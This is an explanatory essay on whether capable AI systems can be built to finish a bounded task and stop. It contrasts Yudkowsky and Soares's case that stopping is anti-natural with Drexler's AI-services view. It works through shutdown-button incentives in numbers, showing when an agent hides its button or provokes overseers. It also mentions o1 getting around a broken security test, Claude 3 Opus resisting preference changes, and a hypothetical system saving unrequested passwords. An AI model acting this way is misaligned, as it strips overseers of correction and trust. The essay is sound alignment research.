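# Whether capable AI systems can be built to finish a bounded task and stop

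## What a finished task is, and what it means to call stopping anti-natural

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. One of its older disputes is whether a very capable AI system, given a limited job, can do it well enough and then stop, or whether it will keep working to make success more certain and more complete.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, think the disposition to stop is hard to produce by training, and that a system that has it tends to lose it as its abilities grow. Other researchers think bounded work is ordinary and learnable, for different reasons. Eric Drexler argues from AI services that each deliver one limited result, Paul Christiano from agents guided by an overseer's approval, and Alex Turner and Quintin Pope from the way training forms values.

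The dispute matters because a system that never counts its job as done can always use more time, more computing power and fewer interruptions, whether the job is curing a disease or filling a bucket. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent that finishes its task and stops has much less reason to pursue them.

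### What counts as a bounded task

The usual definition comes from *Task (AI goal)* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote. It defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a bounded region of space, in limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" meets none of these conditions, because it covers paperclips anywhere, at any future date, and more effort always gives a better result. "Fill this cauldron before 1 pm" seems to meet all three.

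By including the words "as fully as possible", the definition requires that, past some point, further effort would no longer count as an improvement by the agent's own criterion. Limited effort alone doesn't make a goal a task, because an agent can also do an acceptable amount of paperclip-making with limited effort.

Yudkowsky's interest in such goals was practical. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to handle roughly the range of problems that people can) that carries out a series of limited orders from its users, unlike a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. The task-directed system can ask its user questions along the way, and its builders can limit its power to what the job needs. They also have less to specify, since describing "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing patients and other side effects is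 hard, but probably easier than describing everything people value. Even so, according to the page, the switch might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

### The cauldron, with numbers

The stock example is the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom carries water until the workshop floods. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, recast the broom as a computer program. Mickey writes a function that scores outcomes. The program searches the available actions, predicts the score each would lead to, and picks one with a high predicted score. A system that searches this way is called an optimizer.

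Outcomes are uncertain, so the program needs a way to handle chance. It can multiply the score of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. The total is the action's expected utility, "utility" being the usual name for the score, and a system that always takes the highest one is an expected-utility maximizer. (Soares's broom only takes the best action it can find in the time it has. The argument doesn't need unlimited computing power.)

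Let the utility be 1 if the cauldron is full at the deadline and 0 otherwise. If an action fills the cauldron with probability p, its expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. So the broom maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full. The utility can't exceed 1, however many extra buckets the broom adds.

But p, the probability that the cauldron is full, never quite reaches 1. Arbital points out that the broom's cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupt, and Soares adds that the cauldron might leak, or that "full" might mean slightly above the brim. A sensible reasoner keeps some small probability on each possibility, and each gives the broom a reason to fetch more water.

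In this invented example, one bucket gives a probability of 0.99, a second effort (another bucket, or a check for leaks) raises it to 0.999, a third to 0.9999, and so on. The last two columns subtract a penalty for every effort after the first.

| Efforts made | Probability the cauldron is full | Gain from the latest effort | Net value at 0.001 per extra effort | Net value at 0.0001 per extra effort |
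|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.009 | **0.998** | 0.9989 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9979 | **0.9997** |
| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99699 | 0.99969 |

A maximizer with no penalty for effort never stops, because each value in the second column is higher than the one above it. With a penalty of 0.001 per extra effort, it makes the second effort, which gains 0.009, but skips the third, which would gain 0.0009. If the penalty is 0.0001, it also makes the third effort but not the fourth.

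The goal and its ceiling on utility are the same in all of these cases, so the ceiling does not by itself make a system stop. A penalty on effort can, but the stopping point then depends on the size of the penalty and shifts when actions take less effort.

How far the stopping point moves depends on the job. In the table, each effort removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, so cutting the penalty per effort to a tenth adds only one more trip to the well. But doubt may shrink more slowly. Suppose one effort leaves a one-half chance of failure, two leave a third, three a quarter, and so on. With a penalty of 0.001 per effort, the maximizer then makes 31 efforts, and with a penalty of 0.0001 it makes 99. Anyone who relies on these penalties to limit a system's efforts needs to know how quickly effort reduces doubt in its job and how small the penalties will become.

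### Satisficers and mild optimization

A satisficer instead accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, the plan "one bucket" passes with a score of 0.99, so the broom carries it out and is done. Effort plays no part in this rule, so making buckets easier to fetch gives the broom no new reason to fetch a second one. Arbital says, with a cautious "we think", that this rule does describe a real task.

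The 0-or-1 score is already a satisficing utility function, because it rates each outcome as either satisfactory or not. The maximizing broom still floods the workshop because it maximizes the *probability* of a satisfactory outcome. Satisficing helps only if the threshold applies to the expected utility of plans.

Even then, the threshold permits too much, because flooding the workshop also scores above 0.95. The broom stops after one bucket because it considers the plan that takes the least work first and accepts the first plan that passes, but the threshold doesn't require that order. A satisficer may also accept a plan to build a maximizer to do the job, though that problem concerns delegation more than the task itself.

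Even a system with a properly bounded goal may contain an open-ended optimizer, such as a subprocess that improves memory use as far as possible. In a text reproduced in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, Yudkowsky proposes applying limits at every level of the system's thought. For example, the system would list ten members of a category, never all of them, and would search for a strategy only until it finds one or five minutes have passed.

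That is close to what alignment researchers call mild optimization, which means searching for a good solution without pursuing the most extreme one. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. It does so and stops, and has no drive to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

Mildness and low impact are different properties. A system might minimize its side effects as relentlessly as any other maximizer pursues its goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient dies, since a survivor would go on to have all sorts of effects. A mild optimizer would get the side effects fairly low and stop there. But a mild search that ignored impact might find an easy method that turns galaxies into pink cars. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small, clearly achievable goal with a penalty on side effects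 and a mild search.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the best-known attempt to turn mildness into an exact rule. Roughly, it picks at random from the top 1 per cent of expected outcomes instead of steering towards the single best one.

### Where the word "anti-natural" comes from

The term "anti-natural" came to this subject from work on corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let its developers correct it, change its goals or shut it down. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Item 23 was that corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by their results. A machine sent to fetch coffee can't deliver it after being switched off, so almost any task gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Yudkowsky added that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow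 its own shutdown without trying to cause it.

Yudkowsky thought an anti-natural property could exist but would be hard to produce by training. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he compared a deferential AI with a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and has no other defect. He thought such a mind was possible and might even have a fairly simple description. But it would have to permanently refuse to learn how to correct or work around the error, and anyone trying to train it would be working against everything else the system was learning.

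The discussion moved from shutdown to finishing a job as the meaning of "corrigibility" widened. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, which Yudkowsky also posted in 2022, challenged readers to list the principles they would build into a "Bounded Thing", a system meant to carry out a single task or class of tasks without destroying the world. His own list has more than a dozen principles. "Taskishness", which is the bounded task of Arbital's definition, and mild optimization are near the top, and shutdownability is much further down. Once stopping was treated as part of corrigibility, the suspicion about corrigibility as a whole extended to stopping too.

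Christiano disputed this suspicion in a reply to the same post. He thought corrigibility was likely to be "crisp and natural" among systems that their overseer judges to perform well, because keeping the overseer informed is a different kind of behaviour from winning approval by deceit.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their view in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, which the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints, calls corrigibility anti-natural because it runs counter to the machinery behind powerful general intelligence. Another page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, makes a claim of the same form about stopping, though it doesn't use the word "anti-natural". It says that pushing on the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning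 than pushing a little, not too much, and building nothing else that pushes harder. Calling stopping anti-natural therefore extends their term slightly, in a way they would presumably accept.

The 2024 post *Simplifying Corrigibility* uses a narrower definition, calling a property anti-natural if a ranking of end states cannot straightforwardly capture it. By this definition, the post argues, the only anti-natural part of the Bounded Thing is its lack of resistance to having its goals changed. Low impact is not anti-natural, because one can rank end states by how closely they resemble the starting state and how easily the world could return to it.

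By this definition, stopping is partly anti-natural. A ranking of end states can put a dry workshop above a flooded one, and water left in the well above water spent, so it can capture much of what people want from a finished task. It can't capture contentment with a 0.95 chance of success. If a full cauldron ranks above an empty one, a maximizer with that ranking will always prefer a 0.9999 chance of filling it to a 0.95 chance. A satisficer is indifferent between the two because of how it chooses, which a ranking of end states doesn't include. A commenter on the post raised a related difficulty about manipulation, asking how anyone could tell from the physical universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated a person in 2032. It may be just as hard to tell from the end state whether a broom stopped at five past twelve or at ten to one.

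The two senses call for different kinds of argument. We can work out on paper whether a ranking can express a property, but whether the property conflicts with how intelligence works depends on facts about intelligence that nobody fully understands.

### Impossible, hard to train, or easily lost

People who argue about bounded AI often conflate the claims that it is impossible, that training is unlikely to produce it, and that it does not stay bounded as it becomes more capable.

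The claim that stopping is impossible is the easiest to deal with, because the people blamed for it don't hold it. Yudkowsky began his 2022 list by saying that nothing in it was impossible in principle. He guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. Soares said in a 2017 talk that shutting down a very capable system is possible but takes extra, deliberate design work. The Arbital rule described earlier also seems to define a real task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi constructs an agent whose preferences come in five strictly ordered parts, including deference to its overseer, low impact and a bounded reward for the task. He proves that it behaves corrigibly in the off-switch game, a simple model in which an AI can let a human switch it off or prevent it. The proof doesn't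 show how to train a neural network to have those preferences, but it does show that the idea is coherent.

Yudkowsky and Soares do claim that training is unlikely to find the disposition. Developers produce current systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps towards better scores. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* imagines a large international project that penalizes an AI for doing too much, for putting too much effort into easy problems, and for persisting too long. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that even this would yield "something like a surface patch", with no stable machinery for laziness underneath.

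They also predict that the behaviour would not last in a superintelligent system. This is separate from the claim that stopping is hard to instil, and either could be true without the other. Training might instil stopping quite easily in the systems of 2026 and later methods might gradually remove it, or it might be very hard to instil and then last. Experiments in training systems to stop help show whether the disposition can be learned, but finding out whether it is later lost requires comparing systems of increasing capability, or following one system as it improves.

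"Loss" is ambiguous. A system might stop caring about doing too much, or its disposition might stay the same while acting becomes easier, as with the broom that went from two efforts to three when effort became easier. The same page makes a version of this point about people, who get more done with the same effort when they are smarter and richer. An unchanged reluctance to work then restrains them less and less.

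### Stopping in a test and being disposed to stop

A test shows what a system did in one situation, while its disposition covers what it would do in many, most of them untested. Systems with quite different dispositions can therefore produce the same test result. For example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.995 and a maximizer with a penalty of 0.001 per extra effort both make two efforts with the cauldron and then stop. Watching them for longer at that penalty would reveal no difference, but if the penalty were 0.0001, the maximizer would make a third effort.

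In this example, the examiner can change the price and run the test again. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints an argument about cases where the examiner can't do this. Someone who wants to know whether a colleague would make a safe dictator can appoint him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople can still throw him out, and he knows it. An AI that cannot overpower its developers is in the same position, because its good conduct was observed when the dangerous option was unavailable.

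One reader of that post objected that MIRI's side uses this argument selectively. The supplement treats a 2024 experiment, in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, as something the theory had predicted. But when a follow-up study found that models of about equal ability often don't behave this way, the reader complained, MIRI's side said the theory applied only to superintelligence. Another commenter answered that a model which recognizes a test shows only how it acts in tests it recognizes. That may be so, but it weakens the alarming results as much as the reassuring ones, because failing to stop in an equally artificial test is then no better evidence of a system's disposition than stopping.

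## The case that stopping at good enough resists capability: Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the nature of planning rather than from tests of existing systems, which leave open whether any of those systems has a lasting disposition to stop. Their central claim, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that pushing on reality in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure than pushing a little and building nothing that pushes harder. The limited version needs several restrictions on top of a direction, and all of them have to keep working while the system gets better at finding ways to push.

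They call this "a recurring lesson" of research on the problem, generalizing from experience without offering a proof. They say their comparisons with lazy people simplify something harder to convey: "The deep structure doesn't want to look like that."

Yudkowsky and Soares also talk about what an AI "wants". In their sense, explained in the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it feels anything.

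People seem to be a counterexample, since many of them do a decent day's work and go home. Yudkowsky and Soares ask such people whether they would turn down a friendly genie that offered to wipe out malaria. Yudkowsky had made the general point in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, where he argued that people may have preferences about options they have never had. He allows that some people would do nothing with the universe if they had it. This argument weakens the evidence from modest people, but it doesn't show that their ambitions are endless. Someone could accept the genie's offer because it achieves a large result with little effort, and then stop.

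### Training on hard problems

The first supporting argument concerns what training rewards. Yudkowsky made it about o1, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers, after o1 had worked its way around a broken computer security test. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Developers train AI systems on harder and harder problems, and reinforce the chains of thought that reach a right answer.
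2. Hard problems seldom yield to the first attempt, so those chains of thought tend to include noticing errors, backing up and trying another route.
3. Persistence consists largely of these habits.
4. Therefore training on harder problems makes systems more persistent, whether or not anyone asked for persistence.

Yudkowsky compares organizations that constantly check their work for errors with relaxed ones, where everyone works eight hours, congratulates themselves and leaves. He thinks any version of o1 that would try, reflect and retry on hard questions but give up when a piece of software fails to start would be more complicated than o1 itself.

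In *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, he and Soares explain why selection for performance would favour such machinery. Their example is a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow and goes in to inspect it. While she was inside, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported repeating the trick forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. A fixed routine fails when something unexpected interrupts it, while an animal that steers towards a result can find another way to reach it. Even a little of this ability helps, so selection can build it up gradually.

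The jobs that AI companies advertise seem to require a lot of persistence. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some simple drug might cure Alzheimer's disease, and that an AI might find it without much persistence. They are less sure about cancer, and they think curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic system. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that such a system would also be harder to restrain, because the kind of thinking that lets it get around technical obstacles also lets it get around programmers' guardrails.

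Soares had gone further in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, claiming that AI's weakness at long projects and its lack of desire-like behaviour were "more-or-less the same fact". A critic replied that a system might be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. Someone could ask the same system about Y a minute later, and it isn't clear that it would want the same thing both times.

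The argument from hard problems gives good reason to expect a system to persist until it finds a solution, but stopping concerns what it does afterward. Yudkowsky describes training as reinforcing thinking that reaches a right answer, and nothing in his description rewards work done after that. A system could learn to persist until its own check passes and then hand in the result. The argument from o1 to the flooded workshop needs the further assumption that the system keeps looking for errors after the work looks finished. That assumption is more plausible for a cauldron that might be leaking than for a sum the system has already checked.

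### One drive without a ceiling

The second argument doesn't depend on such a habit. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but a person with enough oxygen doesn't stockpile canisters. The wish to make the world better has no such limit. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who wants both oxygen and a better world is insatiable overall. They expect training to give an AI a great many drives. If even one of them has no ceiling, the AI will always have a use for more resources.

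Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 drives. Each of the first 99 needs one unit of resources, gives one point of value when it gets it, and gains nothing from more. The hundredth gives a mere 0.001 points per unit but never fills up. A system that maximizes total value will spend its resources like this:

| Resources available | Spent on the first 99 drives | Spent on the hundredth | Total value | Hundredth drive's share of the value |
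|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 99.001 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 901 | 99.901 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 999,901 | 1,098.901 | 91% |

With 1,000 units, the hundredth drive supplies less than one per cent of the value but takes 90 per cent of the resources. Making it a thousand times weaker would not change the third column, because resources beyond the ninety-ninth unit do nothing for the other drives.

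The result does depend on expansion carrying no penalty. Suppose the system loses 0.002 points for each unit it acquires, because it dislikes effort or dislikes taking things from people. The hundredth drive would then gain it less than it loses, so it stops at 99 units. But if the system becomes more capable and the penalty falls below 0.001, it will take everything it can reach. The broom in the cauldron example made only one more trip when effort became easier, while this system behaves well until the penalty falls below that threshold and then has no stopping point.

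Yudkowsky and Soares think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of its drives has no ceiling. If each drive independently had a 2 per cent chance of having no ceiling, a system with 10 drives would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such drive, and a system with 100 drives would have an 87 per cent chance. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the same training process shapes all the drives. Training that taught the system to drop finished jobs might put ceilings on most of them at once.

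A drive can also have a limit that the system never quite reaches. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. It could still spend energy making extra sure that the car is red, and then build defences so that nobody ever paints it blue. Arbital's pink-car AI stops because it searches mildly, but a maximizer with nearly the same goal has no reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that can be fully satisfied isn't necessarily safe, since satisfying it might take a whole solar system.

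Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* has a more practical aim but describes a similar difficulty. It proposes giving AI systems the cheap things they seem to want, so that they have less reason to misbehave. One drawback it lists is that more ambitious motives might then take over. It also warns that the method won't work indefinitely as AI systems grow more powerful.

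### Developers, simplicity and self-modification

The third argument is that companies will end up using AI systems that keep working past good enough, even if systems that stop are easy to build. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. The premises are that harder-working systems earn more, that developers retrain or replace the others, and that competitors would carry on if one company held back.

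In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that this has already begun, because AI labs have retrained systems that acted "a bit lazy". But while customers dislike an AI that hands in half a program, they may well be grateful for one that finishes the program and leaves the rest of the computer alone. Retraining against laziness is relevant to stopping after a finished task only if developers can't easily separate the two behaviours, and Yudkowsky and Soares do say that useful work and perseverance are hard to disentangle.

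Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a goal covering everything in a system's picture of the world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. They infer that if training produces a hundred unplanned goals, at least one will probably be a goal that the system can always advance further with a little more energy.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium" because they could modify themselves. A satisficer that would accept a plan to build a maximizer would just as readily accept a plan to turn itself into one.

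Yudkowsky gave his versions of these two claims "with some hesitation". He compares people who try to refute them with complicated designs to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who build a device so complicated that they misjudge one of its parts. He thinks a real refutation would also work against the plain version of the argument.

### Why they are so confident

These arguments might persuade a reader that stopping is doubtful, but Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain than that. According to the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a draft of their supplement said that the intuitions they gained from their own corrigibility research were "the real reason for our particularly strong confidence".

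That research began when Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to write down a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. They set five conditions. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build other agents only if they obey the button too, and otherwise maximize its normal goal.

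The obvious approach is to score the agent by its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button, and by how well it shuts down if somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how many points to give for shutting down. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its work if it can continue, and believes there is a 0.5 chance that the programmers will press the button. By giving up one point's worth of work, it can either hide the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1, or provoke the programmers, which raises the chance to 0.9.

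This agent does best by hiding the button if shutting down earns fewer than 7.75 points, and by provoking the programmers into pressing it if shutting down earns more than 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved the general result that such an agent will give up points to prevent the press when the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press when the reward is too high. They also noted the natural remedy of setting the reward equal to what the agent could get by working, here 10 points.

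The supplement's *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* explains why that remedy doesn't last. The agent's prospects change while the reward stays fixed. In the same example, with the reward at 10:

| Points the agent now expects from its work | Expected score if it leaves the button alone | If it hides the button | If it provokes a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 6, after a setback | 8 | 5.5 | **9.5** |
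| 14, after good luck | 12 | **12.7** | 10.3 |

Some cleverer proposals turned out to describe an agent that acts as though nobody could ever press the button. Such an agent has an incentive to arrange for every setback to terrify the user into pressing it. Because the agent assumes the press can't happen, it concludes that the setback can't happen either.

MIRI held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good answer. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the field has received far less effort than string theory. The difficulty extends beyond their formulas. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about agents that meet a few conditions which look harmless. The theorems suggest that such an agent will often try to control whether anyone presses its shutdown button, and will accept a cost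 to do so. Thornley meant the theorems to guide the search for a solution, since a designer can look for a condition to give up. At least one design, Nayebi's agent with strictly ordered preferences, behaves corrigibly in a simple model.

The shutdown work is weaker evidence about stopping than about shutdown. The fifth condition told the agent to maximize its normal goal, so the researchers were trying to interrupt an agent that works as hard as it can, rather than describe one that finishes. Yudkowsky and Soares wish they had called the problem something like the "preference-learning problem", because they wanted an agent that would let people keep adjusting its preferences. Their broader conclusion, that it is hard to "injure an AI's steering abilities", connects the work to laziness. If a limit on effort is an injury of that kind, the failures suggest that it would be hard to impose too.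 But someone who thinks a bounded goal is just a different thing to steer towards can accept all of those results and still expect stopping to be easy.

### Whether idealized agents say anything about trained ones

A more common complaint is that the agents in these puzzles have a utility function that someone wrote down, and a neural network doesn't. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected to the underlying mathematics, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory of rational choice, which is the source of the idea of maximizing expected utility. The commenter argued that the theory describes people, companies and language models badly, partly because it assumes that thinking takes no resources. A defender compared it to Newton's theory of gravity, which has known flaws but still makes good predictions. Another commenter replied that physicists know when Newton's theory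 applies, but nobody has a rule for when an intelligent agent will behave like a utility maximizer.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they never expected real AI systems to have utility functions that programmers could set at will. They liken the puzzle to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a perfectly smooth slope. A student who can't solve that will do worse with a real ball on a real hill. If correctable minds had a natural shape, they argue, a simple version of it should appear in simple models, and real-world complications "don't make the problem easier". They also think developers need to know the shape to train for it. Someone who has seen a few sums but doesn't know what addition is will struggle to choose training examples, or to test whether a system has learned to add.

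The comparison with physics helps Yudkowsky and Soares less than it seems to. A block that always slides down a perfectly smooth slope may stay still on a rough one, because of the friction that the idealized exercise leaves out. An idealized agent considers every available action, including hiding the button, and ranks them all by a single score. A trained network may have habits that keep it from considering some actions, or rules that it follows without weighing them against its goal. Those habits and rules could work like friction, but they could also wear away as the network becomes better at planning, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

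### What they concede and what they predict

The concessions are larger than one might guess from the book's title. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, training could produce:

- a language model that talks about not wanting to do too much work and acts like a lazy, easily satisfied person;
- one that refuses some verbal temptations to build dangerous servants;
- some real laziness underneath, beyond playing a part.

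Yudkowsky also allows that a version of o1 trained to avoid anything weird might continue to avoid it on problems similar enough to its training problems, as long as it never became smart enough to reflect on what its developers had done to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that none of this laziness will last in an AI that is also useful for developing miracle cures. They expect even a determined international effort to produce a "surface patch" that would fade as the system reflected, grew and modified itself. The patch also would not stop the system from wanting to build an AI without it. More generally, they think that pushing hard for both capability and corrigibility will probably break at least one of them.

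In the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues had already argued that penalties are a superficial fix. They rejected penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers, because the agent would still gain from changing their beliefs and would search for a way to do so that the penalty didn't cover. They wrote that if a toaster burns the bread, nobody fixes it by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil. Applied to laziness, the argument implies that a patched system would stop on the kinds of task where training penalized it for going on, but would keep going on unfamiliar tasks where it sees something to gain.

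Researchers can look for that pattern in existing systems. It is less clear when its absence would count against the prediction, because Yudkowsky and Soares name two thresholds. One is an AI able to do work on the level of curing cancer, which developers could test while it could not overpower them. The other is superintelligence, where a failed test might leave no chance to run another. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to the book, Joe Carlsmith thinks AI systems with alien motivations might still be reliable enough for real use outside the conditions of their training, but he too calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this with systems smarter than people. If an AI reached the first threshold and still stopped when its work was done, on tasks unlike those in its training, Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong about the part of their prediction that anyone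 can safely check.

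## The case from AI services: Drexler, and whether the market rewards stopping

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, starts from what people use AI systems for, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares start from the nature of planning. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) observes that AI reaches its users as products, such as translation, image recognition and web search. Each does a job for someone who wants the result soon and at a reasonable cost. Drexler calls these products services and says they typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

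If Drexler is right, stopping needs no special explanation. A translation system returns the translated page and then has nothing to do until the next one arrives, so it doesn't have to be trained to stop.

Drexler argues that a collection of narrow AI services can do any task, although no single service has to, because developing a new service is also a service. Developers decide what a system should do, choose a range of possible designs and a measure of success, search for a design that scores well, test it and release it. AI systems can take over these steps one at a time, and each step has a budget and a deadline. When someone brings a job that no existing system can do, the development services build one that can. Drexler calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services.

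He adds that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and so is optimizing the system that does the optimizing. AI could therefore speed up AI research, with no obvious limit, even if no machine rewrites itself.

Separating development from use also gives some reason to doubt the claim that a disposition to stop is easily lost. People learn on the job, so their habits can drift while they work. An AI company can train a system, freeze it and release copies that stay the same until the next version, so the system can't lose the disposition by retraining itself halfway through a job. The next version might lack it, but developers can test that version before they release it.

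### Optimization as a constraint

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a better optimizer to find more ways to affect the world. Drexler thinks the assumption that better performance means less constrained behaviour is "exactly wrong" for bounded tasks. He compares AI systems to vehicles such as racing cars, which can't carry a load of passengers, and buses, which will never set a land speed record. The harder engineers optimize a vehicle for its purpose, the more they strip out whatever doesn't serve that purpose, because anything extra adds weight, takes up space or costs money.

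Drexler writes that fully optimized AI systems will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Modelling parts of the world that don't matter to the task takes computing time, and so does planning to acquire resources. A system that does neither will be just as good and cost less to run, so developers who care about cost will end up with that system.

Drexler's case requires the objective to have limits in space, time and scope. The measure of success must also penalize the system for the resources it uses and for its effects outside the task. He considers these conditions natural for services. Developers who want tighter limits on the system can also set the penalty for computing above its market price.

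In the cauldron example, the broom itself weighed an effort penalty before each trip, but in Drexler's picture the developers do the weighing and discard designs that fetch needless water. The broom they keep may never consider a third bucket. If fetching a bucket later took fewer resources, that wouldn't change until the developers optimized the broom again to account for it.

### Broad knowledge in a narrow job

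Drexler argues that keeping a system to its task often doesn't require limiting what it knows. His main example is machine translation. A very good translator would have to know about chemistry, sport, history and human motives, because texts mention all of them, but its job would still only be to turn one string of text into another.

Google's translation systems of the time already showed signs of this. They had learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a single network could handle twelve language pairs. Inside that network, sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers whatever their language. The system applied all this knowledge to translating the sentence it was given.

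Nobody had written down what translating is or where the job ends. The training examples, the measure of quality and the limits on computing defined both implicitly. Examples were enough for translation, at least, which partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers need to understand what a disposition consists of before they can train for it.

But translation is an easy case. The task ends when the text does, the system takes no action in the world, and polishing a sentence for too long would only cause a delay. Drexler leaves open how many tasks are like this. He also warns that the same breadth of knowledge could create enormous risks if it served an autonomous company that maximizes its profits without restriction.

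### Small goals and large intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. People often cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine might pursue a terrible goal, and Drexler points out that it also allows such a machine to pursue a small one.

Bounding a system's task limits instrumental convergence. Bostrom says a wide range of goals lead to five shared subgoals: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Drexler notes that a wide range is not all goals. A key condition is that the goals concern the future. Google's translator has no goal beyond the current sentence, so resources that arrive next year won't improve the translation, however much intelligence goes into it.

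The argument from the orthogonality thesis shows that a bounded superintelligence is possible, which Yudkowsky and Soares already accept. It can't show that training tends to produce one, because the thesis doesn't cover which goals are common. Drexler needs his claim about optimization to support that further conclusion.

Drexler still expects the five subgoals to appear, but in the economy as a whole, as what he calls tropisms. (In botany, a tropism is a growth response that involves no plan, such as a plant bending towards light.) Driverless cars protect themselves and missiles don't, because owners want cars that don't crash. Companies keep useful software and scrap the rest, so the software that remains looks as if it had been trying to survive. Hardware improves through many separate projects, each with its own deadline.

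Even if every AI service stopped on time, an economy of such services could keep growing and gathering resources, because people and companies would keep ordering more. Drexler thinks it would be a mistake to describe this growth as the will of a single agent. Still, it means that his case for stopping applies only to individual systems, not to the economy they form.

### What the measure has to charge for

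Suppose a developer compares three versions of a system that does office work. The first stops when the job is done. The second keeps checking its work, which makes it slightly more reliable but uses, say, three times as much computing. The third also stops, but while working it saves a spare set of passwords that the job didn't require.

| Version | Success rate | Computing used | Score for success alone | Score after a charge of 0.01 per unit of computing | The same, with a further 0.1 for effects outside the task |
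|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when done | 0.970 | 1.00 | 0.970 | **0.9600** | **0.9600** |
| Goes on checking | 0.980 | 3.00 | **0.980** | 0.9500 | 0.9500 |
| Stops, but saves passwords | 0.970 | 1.01 | 0.970 | 0.9599 | 0.8599 |

If the developer measures only success, the version that keeps checking beats the version that stops, and stronger optimization makes this problem worse. If the measure also penalizes computing use, the version that stops wins, as Drexler says it should.

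But the charge does almost nothing to discourage saving passwords. Waste is a good argument against off-task activity that takes a lot of computing, but saving passwords takes very little. The third version scores only 0.0001 lower than the first, while in a thousand trials chance alone would typically shift either version's success rate by about 0.005. Only the final column clearly separates the two versions, and to fill it in the developer has to notice side effects, which often don't show up on a bill as computing does. Drexler proposes AI models that predict what people would disapprove of, which would help to the extent that those models see everything the system does.

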